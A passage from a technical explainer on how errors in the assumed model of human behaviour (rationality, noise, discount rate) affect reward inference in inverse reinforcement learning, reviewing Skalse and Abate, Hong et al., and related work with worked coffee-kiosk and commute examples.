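Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first worked out the exact case, where ε is zero and the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. The only permitted transformations of the reward are then potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. Shaping and redistribution don't change a Boltzmann-rational policy, while scaling the reward by c has the same effect as multiplying β by c. A wrong β is therefore the only harmless error for the Boltzmann-rational model in this strict sense. By the same argument, the only harmless error for the entropy model is a wrong α.

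The factor c can differ between reward functions, so the true β can depend on what the person wants. For example, the error is still harmless if a commuter concentrates harder when her job depends on punctuality. The 2023 theorem also lets the assumed β vary with the reward, but the later long paper by Skalse and Abate holds it fixed, with good reason. If the assumed β fell exactly as fast as the rewards grew, the model could never predict a nearly even split between the drinks, and condition 3 would fail for a customer who buys them almost equally often.

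Other models probably have a harmless error of this kind too. Most sensible models are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the reward makes only a small change in the policy. Suppose a continuous model's policy did not depend on the reward's scale. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave the policy unchanged, so by continuity it would have to match the policy for a reward of zero. Every reward would then produce the same behaviour, making the model useless. A useful continuous model's policy must therefore depend on scale for some rewards, so the model can have the scale wrong without changing the ordering.

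A β that varies from state to state is not harmless in the strict sense. Suppose the commuter has β = 1 at home but only 0.5 at the junction, where her phone distracts her. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout, and is free to set all three arrival rewards, infers 5 for early, 3.75 for on time and 0 for late. Other answers fit too, but they give the same ordering. The inferred early reward is half its true value, but the inferred on-time reward is slightly less than half. As a result, the learner ranks the policy of taking the junction route and hurrying nine times in ten above the direct train, by 3.49 to 3.38, whereas the true reward ranks the train higher.

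### Keeping only the best policies

In that example, the best plan is still to take the junction route and hurry. Many more errors are harmless if the inferred reward only has to get the optimal policies right. Any transformation that keeps the same actions optimal is then permitted, however much it changes the gaps between good and bad actions.

In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational model then tolerates any true model in which the person takes every action with positive probability (full support) and the most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones. The noise can vary by state and doesn't have to follow an exponential formula. For example, a customer who likes coffee best, then tea, then juice could buy coffee on 80% of mornings and each of the others on 10%. A Boltzmann learner would identify her favourite but infer that tea and juice are equally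 good. If her true rewards are 1 for coffee, 0.8 for tea and 0 for juice, the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of 0.42 from the true one.

The full-support requirement comes from condition 3. Skalse and Abate think most reasonable algorithms would not need it, because such algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as a rare one.

The requirement that the best action be the most likely one is more serious. It allows for random slips but not systematic mistakes, and even another standard model can violate it. An entropy-maximising commuter with α = 1 takes the junction route on only 46% of mornings, even though it is better. A Boltzmann learner would infer that the direct train is better for her, and an assistant that acted on this would leave her 0.45 worse off each morning.

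The optimality model tolerates no error, whether the aim is the whole ordering or only the best policies. For the whole ordering, it fails condition 2 except in an environment with one state and two actions, because many reward functions share their optimal actions but rank other policies differently. For the best policies alone, the version in which the person takes each optimal action some of the time passes condition 2. But any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal also leaves this model's prediction unchanged, so f ∘ t is always f. At the kiosk, a learner using this model would assume that every drink the commuter has ever bought is a favourite. Since she has bought all three, it would infer that she likes them equally.

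In the exact case, a model has room for error only if its predictions depend on some feature of the reward that doesn't matter for the purpose, as the Boltzmann-rational model's predictions depend on scale. If the person's behaviour doesn't determine the ordering for a learner that knows g, no other f can guarantee the right ordering either. This holds only approximately when ε is positive, because a learner with the wrong model can then have a better guarantee than one with the right model, by at most a factor of two.

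### Allowing a small error

With ε above zero, t can also change the ordering slightly. Under the STARC distance it can use shaping, redistribution and scaling as freely as before, plus one other change, t₂, of limited size:

‖R − t₂(R)‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε),

where c(R) is the smallest version of R, from the first step of the STARC calculation. For small ε the limit is about 2ε‖c(R)‖.

This formula comes from the long paper by Skalse and Abate, which states it for ε below 0.5. Their 2024 conference paper has sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)) instead, which is about half as large. Its proof omits the halving at the end of the STARC calculation, so it treats ε as the full distance between the two standardised rewards.

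At the kiosk, ‖c(R)‖ is about 0.75, so with ε = 0.1 the corrected limit is 0.149 and the old one is 0.075. If the commuter chooses as though tea were worth 0.94 to her instead of 0.8, the inferred reward is 0.07 from the true one. That is within the permitted 0.1, but the old limit excludes this case. The old formula at least erred on the side of caution, since everything it permits is also within the corrected limit.

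The limit has to hold for every reward function, and it is proportional to ‖c(R)‖, which is small when the person has little reason to prefer one policy to another. For someone who values the drinks at 1,000.01, 1,000 and 1,000, the limit at ε = 0.1 is about 0.0016.

Allowing a small error does not help the optimality model. Two reward functions with the same optimal actions can be far apart, so condition 2 fails for every ε below a cut-off that depends on the environment. At the kiosk the cut-off is about 0.87. For example, the rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0.99) both make coffee the favourite but are 0.86 apart.

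### Inferring the behavioural model as well

We have so far treated the assumed behavioural model as fixed. The learner can't avoid guessing the model by inferring it from the same data, because observation alone doesn't determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that there is no unique way to split a policy into a reward and a planning algorithm (roughly, a behavioural model).

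The kiosk purchases fit a Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 and reward (1, 0.8, 0). They fit a second commuter equally well, one whose reward is (−1, −0.8, 0) and who acts on the opposite of what she wants. They also fit someone with no preferences who buys the three drinks in those proportions out of habit. Cao and colleagues showed that observing more environments can reduce ordinary ambiguity, but that doesn't help here because the second commuter would behave just like the first in every environment.

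Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations can't distinguish the true split from others that lead to high regret. The contrary commuter is hardly more complicated to describe than the ordinary one, since her description adds only two minus signs. The explanation from habit might even be simpler than the truth, because a full account of someone's wants and biases contains more information than a description of the behaviour they produce.

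This matters because an assistant has to act on the reward, and with the reversed one it would bring her juice every morning. It wouldn't matter if the aim were only to predict her purchases. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two, makes this point about theories with identical predictions, where either one will do in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs simple "normative" assumptions that observation can't supply, such as that she usually buys what she likes.

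Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried learning the planning algorithm in practice. They trained a differentiable planner, which can be adjusted in small steps until it matches the demonstrator's planning, instead of assuming a particular bias such as risk aversion or short-sightedness. Learning the planner could give a better reward than relying on a wrong assumption, but this gain was far smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with the differentiable approximation. They recommended a middle ground between learning from data and using what psychologists already know about human biases. The loss from approximate planning is an engineering problem and may well have shrunk since 2019, but better planners don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

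*Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) built known biases into the model of human behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. A known bias can even help the learner. In one of the paper's examples, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her path reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is optimistic can tell which one it is.

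*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) interprets Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a choice between assuming the behavioural model and learning it from data, and takes the second option. For general behaviour, its method needs training demonstrations from the same distribution as the new ones, including the same behavioural model. It also needs the correct reward for each training demonstration, so somebody must already know what those people wanted. This seems a fair way round the impossibility result, since the training rewards supply the missing assumption. But if the commuter makes different mistakes from the people in the training set, f differs from g again, and the learned model has to meet the same four conditions as one written by hand.

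## Small errors of any form in the predicted behaviour

The designers of a behavioural model may be able to check that its predictions are off by only a percentage point or two, without knowing what form the errors take. Proofs show that a nearly correct model does not always lead to a nearly correct reward, but that under stronger assumptions the error in the inferred reward is small on average.

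Skalse and Abate call the true model g a *δ-perturbation* of the assumed model f if g ≠ f and the two models' policies are at most δ apart for every reward function. The distance between policies could be the Euclidean distance between their choice probabilities. The definition covers any kind of mistake whose effect on behaviour is always small. Sampling noise has a similar effect, since a learner that estimates a policy from a finite record gets it slightly wrong.

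Whether f tolerates all such errors depends on a property of f alone. The model is *separating* if reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart:

d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies d(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ.

Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation exactly when f is separating. (They consider only perturbations whose policies f can also produce, as condition 3 requires.)

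To prove this, suppose f is separating and the learner finds a reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R∗). Since g(R∗) is within δ of f(R∗), f(R_h) is too. Because f is separating, R_h is then within ε of R∗. Now suppose f is not separating, so that some R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart but lead to policies within δ of each other. Let g be the same as f except that it swaps these two policies. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f, but when the true reward is R₁, the learner can infer R₂.

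### People who hardly care

Under the STARC distance, the Boltzmann-rational and entropy models are not separating for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1, because people can be nearly indifferent between their options.

Suppose a customer at the kiosk values coffee, tea and juice at 0.01, 0.008 and 0. With β = 1, she buys them on 33.5%, 33.4% and 33.1% of mornings. A customer with the opposite reward, (−0.01, −0.008, 0), buys them on 33.2%, 33.3% and 33.5%. If the first customer has a slight habit of picking up the juice because it is nearest the till, her purchases could match the second customer's exactly, with no drink's share changing by more than 0.4 percentage points. The learner would then infer the opposite of her true reward, which is at a STARC distance of 1 from it. If the rewards were smaller, a weaker habit would be enough.

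The same argument works for any continuous model. When R is close to zero, R and −R have nearly the same values, so a continuous model maps them to nearly the same policy. Skalse and Abate add that a similar result holds for any other distance that is sound and complete. The argument doesn't apply to the optimality model, which isn't continuous, but that model already fails condition 2 for small ε.

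Skalse and Abate proved that requiring every reward function to have the same Euclidean size, or at least a minimum size, does not help. Either requirement excludes rewards close to zero, which seem unlikely both as a description of what someone wants and as the output of a learning algorithm. But potential shaping can make a reward function bigger without making any preference stronger. At the kiosk, shaping adds the same constant to every drink's reward. The rewards (1.004, 1.002, 0.994) and (0.996, 0.998, 1.006) have the same size, about 1.73, and neither is near zero. They rank the drinks in opposite orders, yet under both the customer buys each drink about a third of the time.

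Nearly even choices can mean that a person barely cares which option she gets or that she chooses carelessly, and a reversed ranking does more harm in the second case. The first customer barely cares, so she loses at most 0.01 a morning when an assistant brings her the wrong drink. STARC still counts this as the worst possible error because it measures the loss relative to the gap between her best and worst policies. A customer with β = 0.01 and a reward of (1, 0.8, 0) buys the three drinks in the same proportions, but she would lose a hundred times as much from the reversed ranking.

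### A demonstrator built around the data

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative result of a different kind. Their learner doesn't infer a value for every step separately. It fits a list of parameters θ that determine the reward function, and it uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

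D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where p is the person's actual distribution over actions and q is the predicted one. The divergence is zero when the two match. It becomes large when the model gives very little probability to something the person often does.

The theorem of Hong and colleagues applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any recorded data and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a demonstrator who stays within that limit in every state and for every θ, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues put the squared error at more than half the squared width of the parameter range. That can't be right in general, because if the inferred value is in the middle of the range, no value in the range is that far from it. Their construction does support an error of about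 half the width.

This demonstrator follows the assumed model except at the true θ, which is chosen to be far from the inferred one. At that θ, the demonstrator's probability density is raised in a narrow strip around each recorded action until it is at least as high as anywhere else. Every recorded action is then one the demonstrator is "most likely" to take, which is the condition Hong and colleagues use to try to exclude unlucky data. If the strips are narrow enough, they contain almost no probability, so the divergence stays below the limit. The learner still uses the assumed model, so it infers the same θ as before.

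Their example has one state and actions a between 0 and 1, with reward

r(a) = a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ).

When θ is near 1, the reward is close to a, so high actions are best, and when θ is near 0, low actions are best. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees a single action of 0.99, and infers a θ near 1. (Hong and colleagues use an action of exactly 1, but at that action the formula gives zero reward for every θ below 1.) The demonstrator follows the same model, except that when θ is below 0.001, the density in a tiny strip around the observed action is a billion times higher. The true θ can therefore be close to 0, so the inferred value can be wrong by almost the whole range.

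But these "most likely" actions are rare. If the strip is narrow enough to keep the divergence at 0.001, the demonstrator picks an action inside it only about once in 20,000 times. A longer record of the same demonstrator would consist almost entirely of other actions, more of them low than high, and would lead the learner to a θ near 0. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice, since the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. Near-indifference is the more serious problem because an ordinary habit can cause the error, and more data doesn't correct it.

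### A bound on the average error

Hong and colleagues' main result is positive. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity,

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ D( π∗(· | s; θ∗) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ∗) ) ].

On the left, E averages the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true parameters θ∗ over the data sets that the person might produce. On the right, π∗ is the person's actual policy and π̃ is the policy that the learner's model predicts for the true parameters. Here E averages the divergence between the two policies over the states that the person visits, giving later visits less weight. Wrong predictions about states she never reaches, or about rewards she doesn't have, add nothing to the bound.

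The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action changes with the parameters. Strong log-concavity requires that, for every state, every action and every pair of parameter values θ and θ′,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient, or slope, with respect to θ. (The paper has θ − θ′ in the middle term, which is a slip.) In other words, a graph of the action's log-probability against θ must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The log-probability can have only one peak.

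The bound has a short proof when data is unlimited. In that case, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̃ minimizes the average divergence between the person's policy and the model's policy. This divergence is at least zero at θ̃ and equals the average on the right-hand side of the bound at θ∗, so it rises by at most that average between θ̃ and θ∗. Log-concavity implies that it rises by at least (c/2)x² at a distance x from the minimum. Therefore (c/2) times the squared distance between θ̃ and θ∗ is at most that average, which gives the bound.

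This argument requires only the learner's model to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's behaviour is log-concave, which would be much harder to check. They leave out sampling error because they define the true parameters as the ones the correct model would fit to the same data.

Suppose a customer chooses between coffee and tea, and θ is how much more she values coffee. With β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she chooses coffee. If the learner knows that θ lies between −2 and 2, then c is 0.105. Suppose the true θ is 1. The model predicts that she buys coffee on 73% of mornings, but she buys it on 70%. The divergence is 0.0024, so the squared error is at most 0.046 and the error is at most 0.21. The learner infers a θ of 0.85, an error of 0.15.

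The bound gets worse quickly as the range of possible preferences grows. If θ could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c would fall to 0.0066 and the bound on the error would rise to 0.85. If θ could take any value, c would be zero and there would be no bound. This is because someone with a very strong preference almost always makes the same choice, so strengthening the preference further hardly changes her behaviour.

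### When log-concavity fails

Under log-concavity, an action cannot become less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues find this restriction natural in many cases. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her will not make her choose vanilla.

They also give a counterexample. In a three-by-three grid, a person in the centre goes up with probability proportional to exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)). Going up is the best choice when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. This could happen if going up gave her a choice of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, while another direction led to a prize worth 6. If she goes up, θ could be 1 or 9, and a small change in her other behaviour could switch the estimate from one to the other. Plans with several possible destinations are common, so such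 cases may not be rare. In their experiments, Hong and colleagues find that many natural biases satisfy the assumption, but Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined.

Strong log-concavity also fails when the learner can choose every entry of the reward function. Adding 1 to the value of each drink changes three parameters but leaves the customer's behaviour the same. Her log-probabilities don't change in that direction, so c is zero. Potential shaping causes the same problem in every environment. Hong and colleagues avoid it by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the data best. The assumption is reasonable when the learner infers only one or two numbers, but Skalse and Abate point out that it is false in most real cases.

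They also object to the squared parameter error, which has the same weakness as any Euclidean distance between rewards. Hong and colleagues chose this distance because they wanted a result that didn't depend on where the reward would be used. In some environments a small difference between two rewards leads to a large loss, so they could not bound the loss itself without knowing the environment. They acknowledge that better measures exist, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

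### Ten people playing Lunar Lander

In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that small divergences went with small reward errors for several kinds of biased demonstrators, including those who had wrong discount rates, held false beliefs about consequences or were still learning. They then repeated the test with human data.

In the game Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft down onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer one number, the pad's horizontal position. Ten people played a version with simplified controls, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that assumes near-optimal play could easily infer the wrong position for the pad from this behaviour.

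The researchers treated the imitation policy as the true behaviour and gave the learner a series of increasingly accurate models. Each model followed the imitation policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy the rest of the time. As α rose, the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell, and no small error in the model led to a very bad estimate. The same pattern held when they kept the learner's model near-optimal and blended the demonstrator's behaviour instead.

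These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The "true" behaviour was an imitation of ten people's pooled play, which may not match how any of them plays. Raising α corrects every bias at once, but a real improvement to a model might fix only some of them. The game also gives a large reward for landing on the pad and a penalty for crashing, so the players were far from indifferent.

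Larger errors in the model can do more damage. In simulations, *Human irrationality* found that always assuming Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward by much more than accuracy varied from one bias to another. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, which allows a large error when the divergence is large. But it suggests that the standard model is often too far from a biased person's behaviour for the bound to guarantee a small error.

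*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gets a positive result by limiting the form of the error. Some reward near the expert's true reward must explain her behaviour under the model, even if the true reward doesn't. The learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the expert does, apart from estimation error. The result excludes experts whose behaviour has no randomness, because randomness makes the reward identifiable.

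### How strong a preference has to be

The same error in the model can leave the inferred ranking unchanged for one person and reverse it for another. The customer who preferred coffee to tea by 1 bought coffee on 70% of mornings instead of the predicted 73%, and the learner inferred a preference of 0.85. For a customer who prefers coffee by only 0.1, the model predicts that she will buy coffee on 52.5% of mornings. If she also buys it three percentage points less often than predicted, the learner infers that she prefers tea by 0.02.

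The parameter errors are similar, 0.15 and 0.12, and both are within Hong and colleagues' bound. But the STARC distance is 0 for the first customer and 1 for the second, because with only two options the ranking depends entirely on which one she prefers. A guarantee about the ranking therefore requires preferences of some minimum strength.

For two options, this minimum is easy to work out. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 values one option at least m more than the other. She chooses the better one with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If her preference were the other way round, she would choose that same option with a probability of at most 1/(1 + eᵐ). The difference is

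1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1/(1 + eᵐ) = tanh(m/2).

If the model's predictions are off by less than tanh(m/2), her behaviour can't match what the model predicts for someone with the opposite preference. It could still fall in between, where no preference of the required strength fits. If the learner then goes by whichever option she chooses more often, the error must be less than tanh(m/2)/2 to guarantee that the learner infers the right preference.

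| Minimum preference m | Predicted share for the better option | Gap between opposite preferences | Error needed to reverse the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.38 |

With m = 1, the model can be wrong by more than 20 percentage points before the learner gets the preference backwards, but with m = 0.02, an error of half a point is enough. Sampling noise reduces the same margin. After 100 mornings the typical sampling error is five points, which is the whole margin for a preference of 0.2. For other values of β, the gap between the two choice probabilities is tanh(βm/2), so careless choosers need stronger preferences to produce the same gap. With β = 0.1, even a preference of 1 leaves a gap of only 0.05.

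The minimum has to apply to the difference between the options, because shaping can't inflate that difference. In a larger environment, the corresponding quantity is ‖c(R)‖, the size of the smallest version of the reward function. In their long paper, Skalse and Abate accept that suitable assumptions about the true reward could rule out the counterexample near zero, but they expect most of their other negative results to still hold under such assumptions.

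With three or more options, preferences can also be too strong. A customer with β = 1 and a reward of either (20, 10, 0) or (20, 0, 10) buys something other than coffee only about once in 22,000 mornings. The two rewards are 0.5 apart, but they lead to almost identical behaviour because Boltzmann-rational people with very strong preferences act almost like optimal ones.

If ‖c(R)‖ has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero, the Boltzmann-rational model is separating, which means that for every ε above zero there is some δ above zero such that rewards at least ε apart produce policies at least δ apart. This holds because the limits keep the rewards within a closed and bounded range, and the model is continuous and produces different policies from different standardised rewards. The δ may be very small, though, and a researcher would need to know something about the person's preferences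 before choosing the limits.

Comparing the logarithms of the choice probabilities would make the two coffee drinkers easier to tell apart, since one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other to buy tea. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the reward by the error in the estimated log-probabilities, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by factors for how well the data cover the relevant states, plus a term for errors in estimating the values of actions. But it averages these errors over the person's usual behaviour, so errors about drinks she almost never buys hardly count. Watching what she buys when the kiosk has run out of coffee would be a better way to find out whether she prefers tea or juice.

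## Assuming the wrong discount rate

Misjudging the discount rate γ can reverse the ordering of policies, which misjudging β leaves intact. The mistake is easy to make because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. In their long paper they add that reinforcement learning researchers tend to pick a rate somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate was used to produce a given policy.

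### Same behaviour, opposite preferences

In the evening, the commuter can go straight home or walk through a park. Going straight home takes one step, worth 1. The park route takes two steps, worth 0 and then 2. At a discount rate of 0.9, the park route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so she prefers it.

A second reward function gives the two steps of the detour rewards of 90 and −98. At a discount rate of 0.9, this detour is also worth 90 − 0.9 × 98 = 1.8. The second reward function is the first one with potential shaping added, using a potential of 100 in the park, so each of the three standard models predicts the same behaviour for both.

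At a rate of 0.95, the first detour is worth 1.9 and the second is worth 90 − 93.1 = −3.1. Going straight home is still worth 1, so the two reward functions now express opposite preferences, and the STARC distance between them is 1.

The example is a numerical version of one by Skalse and Abate, who prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping at the model's own discount rate. If the learner assumes a rate γ₁ and the true rate is a different rate γ₂, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This is true however close γ₁ and γ₂ are, and whatever rate γ₃ is used in the STARC distance. The only exceptions are environments in which no action affects what happens next.

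The proof uses a reward function made up only of shaping. In the park example, suppose R† gives 0.9 for the first step of the detour, −1 for the second and 0 for going straight home. At a discount rate of 0.9, the detour has a value of 0, so adding any multiple of R† to a reward doesn't change behaviour. At any other rate γ, its value is 0.9 − γ, which isn't zero, so R† and −R† rank the routes in opposite orders and the distance between them is 1.

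Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, γ₃ must differ from at least one of them. If γ₃ differs from the assumed rate γ₁, the learner's model predicts the same policy for two rewards at distance 1, which violates condition 2 of ε-robustness. If γ₃ differs from the true rate γ₂, the person behaves the same way under two rewards at distance 1. The learner can't tell which of the two rewards she has, and by the triangle inequality any reward it infers is at least 0.5 from one of them.

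### Planning with the wrong rate too

The theorem compares the true and inferred rewards at a single rate, but an assistant might plan with the same wrong rate that the learner assumed. Suppose the commuter's true rate is 0.95 and her true rewards for the detour are 0 and 2. She values the detour at 1.9, and with β = 1 she takes it on 71% of evenings. A learner that assumes 0.9 could infer rewards of 90 and about −97.9 from this behaviour. An assistant that also plans with 0.9 would value the detour at 1.9 and correctly send her through the park. If somebody corrected the rate to 0.95 without repeating the inference, the value would drop to −3.0 and the assistant would send her straight home.

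The two errors cancel in this way for any Boltzmann-rational person, as long as the environment stays the same, because a Boltzmann learner correctly identifies the best policies for anyone whose most likely actions are the best ones. The ranking of other policies can still be somewhat wrong, because the assumed rate gives later mistakes the wrong weight.

A new environment removes this protection. If the commuter could end her walk in the park, the assistant would take her there for the 90 and leave her. Even a correct model offers no guarantee when someone uses the inferred reward with a new discount rate. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards can then be at the maximum distance of 1 even if they explain the behaviour equally well.

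### Ruling out large offsetting rewards

Few people would believe that a walk through a park is worth 90 at first and −98 afterwards. The smaller the error in the discount rate, the more extreme the rewards must be to reverse the preference. With an assumed rate of 0.9 and a comparison rate of 0.95, the preference reverses only if the first step is worth more than 16.2 and the second less than −16. The thresholds are 73.8 and −80 for a comparison rate of 0.91, and about 722 and −800 for 0.901.

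Limiting the size of rewards therefore helps. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, shaping can lower the detour's value at a discount rate of 0.95 by at most 0.56, which is too little to reverse a preference of 0.9. It could still reverse a weaker preference, so the guarantee also needs a minimum strength of preference, as it did for other small errors because of near-indifference. If the true and inferred rewards both meet these conditions, a Boltzmann learner's error shrinks to zero as the error in the discount rate does.

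Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the allowed rewards so that no offsetting pairs remain. For instance, the learner might know that only the last step of the detour has any value, good or bad. The detour is then worth γ times that one reward, so its sign and the commuter's preference are the same at every discount rate. Assuming 0.9 when the truth is 0.95 inflates the inferred reward by 5.6% and causes no other error.

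Skalse and Abate point out that the true reward has to be among those the learner allows, and that this is hard to ensure. This commuter also gets 1 for going straight home, but a learner that allows only the last step to matter would value that step at 1 and going straight home at 0. It would still rank the right route highest. But if the park closed and a new route worth 0.5 opened, the assistant would choose the new route, although she would rather go straight home.

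Some restrictions do not work, including the common one that lets the reward depend only on the state a person reaches. Suppose that reaching the park is worth 1 and reaching home is worth 0. At a discount rate of 0.9, the detour through the park is worth 1 more than going straight home. The difference is also 1 if reaching the park is worth −3 and reaching home is worth −40. At 0.95, the detour is still worth 1 more under the first reward function but 1 less under the second.

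A learner can identify rewards of this kind more easily if it can watch several people who want the same thing but differ in patience. Cao and colleagues' identifiability result requires the learner to know these people's discount rates. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the case where the learner doesn't know the rates. One of their examples is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. For the entropy model, they show that if the learner assumes the wrong rates, either no reward function explains everyone's behaviour, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may be false.

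In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount rates allowed any reward function to fit the behaviour. The learner could therefore largely infer the rates from the behaviour, along with the reward. This is encouraging, but it depends on the experts sharing one reward function. If two doctors also disagree about what matters for the patient, the method could wrongly attribute that disagreement to a difference in patience.

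### A bound that grows with the error

Hong and colleagues prove a result that seems to point the other way. They consider a person and a learner's model that both follow the entropy formula and differ only in their discount rates, γ∗ for the person and γ̃ for the model. If there are |A| actions and every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the average KL divergence between the two policies is at most

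2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ∗| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ∗)).

The wrong rate changes the value of what comes after the next step by at most the error in the rate times R_max/(1 − γ̃), which the paper takes as the largest possible value. The same happens at every later step, and adding up these changes gives the factor 1/(1 − γ∗). The paper's main theorem turns the bound on the divergence into a bound on the squared error of the reward parameters.

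The two results are compatible because that last step needs strong log-concavity. The guarantee therefore applies only to learners that infer a few numbers, and those numbers usually can't represent rewards like 90 and −98.

The bound is also very loose. For five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and rates of 0.9 and 0.95, it comes to

2 × 5 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 100 nats,

where a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. For comparison, the coffee drinker who was three percentage points off her model's prediction was 0.0024 nats from it. A divergence of 100 isn't even possible here. With these rewards and an assumed rate of 0.9, the model gives every action a probability of at least about one in two billion, so nobody's behaviour could be more than 21.4 nats away from it.

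The bound is loose partly because the proof adds up the changes in the values of all the actions. Using only the largest change would remove the factor |A| and lower the bound to 20 nats, which is still nearly the maximum. To get the original bound down to 0.01 nats, the learner would have to know the discount rate to within about 0.00001.

Hong and colleagues tested short-sightedness in three simulated gridworlds of eight by four squares, with walls, lava and a goal worth 3. A waypoint worth 1 lay closer to the start, and an agent that entered it got stuck there. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, but 30% of the time it did something other than what it chose. The learner assumed a discount rate of 0.98, at which the goal was the better destination. The demonstrators had lower rates, which made them favour the waypoint. The learner had to infer the goal's value from their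 behaviour, choosing among 64 values between 1 and 4.

The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between the policies, but less than proportionally. The researchers calculated how often the demonstrator would visit each square instead of sampling, so chance did not affect the result. They report that the measured divergences agree with their bound, but almost any result would have, because the bound in these gridworlds is 500 nats for an error of 0.01 in the discount rate. The learner was also inferring a single number within a narrow range, so its error could never exceed 2.

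### Treating a short-sighted person as a noisy planner

*Human irrationality* reports less reassuring results for a learner that ignores short-sightedness altogether. Its main simulations used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and a discount rate of 0.99. Three of the states gave a reward, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for up to 30 steps, and the learner used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function.

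The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true reward, so lower is better. If all 64 rewards are equally likely at the start, a learner that ignores the data scores 4.16. When the person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the learner could do worse than by ignoring the data.

The simulations modelled short-sighted people as either having a low discount rate or planning a fixed number of steps ahead and ignoring everything later. In one gridworld example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer of two rewards because the other is beyond her horizon. The learner wrongly infers that the nearer reward is not much smaller than the farther one, because a Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if this were true.

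A rough model of the bias often avoided most of the damage. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree often did better than learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even mixing up the two kinds of short-sightedness gave better results than assuming there was none. These findings are consistent with the discount theorem, because a set of 64 simple reward functions contains few of the offsetting pairs that the theorem relies on. They suggest that in restricted problems it helps to model someone's patience even when the estimate is poor.

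Like optimism, short-sightedness that the learner models correctly can make a person's reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation, researchers gave a car one of four reward functions and varied how many steps ahead it planned. When the car planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four rewards, and the learner gained 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39. When the car planned three steps ahead, it went off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and the learner gained 0.70 nats. A second inference method estimated the reward directly, and its estimate had a cosine similarity with the true reward of 0.35 at seven steps and 0.999 at three.

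### Hyperbolic discounting

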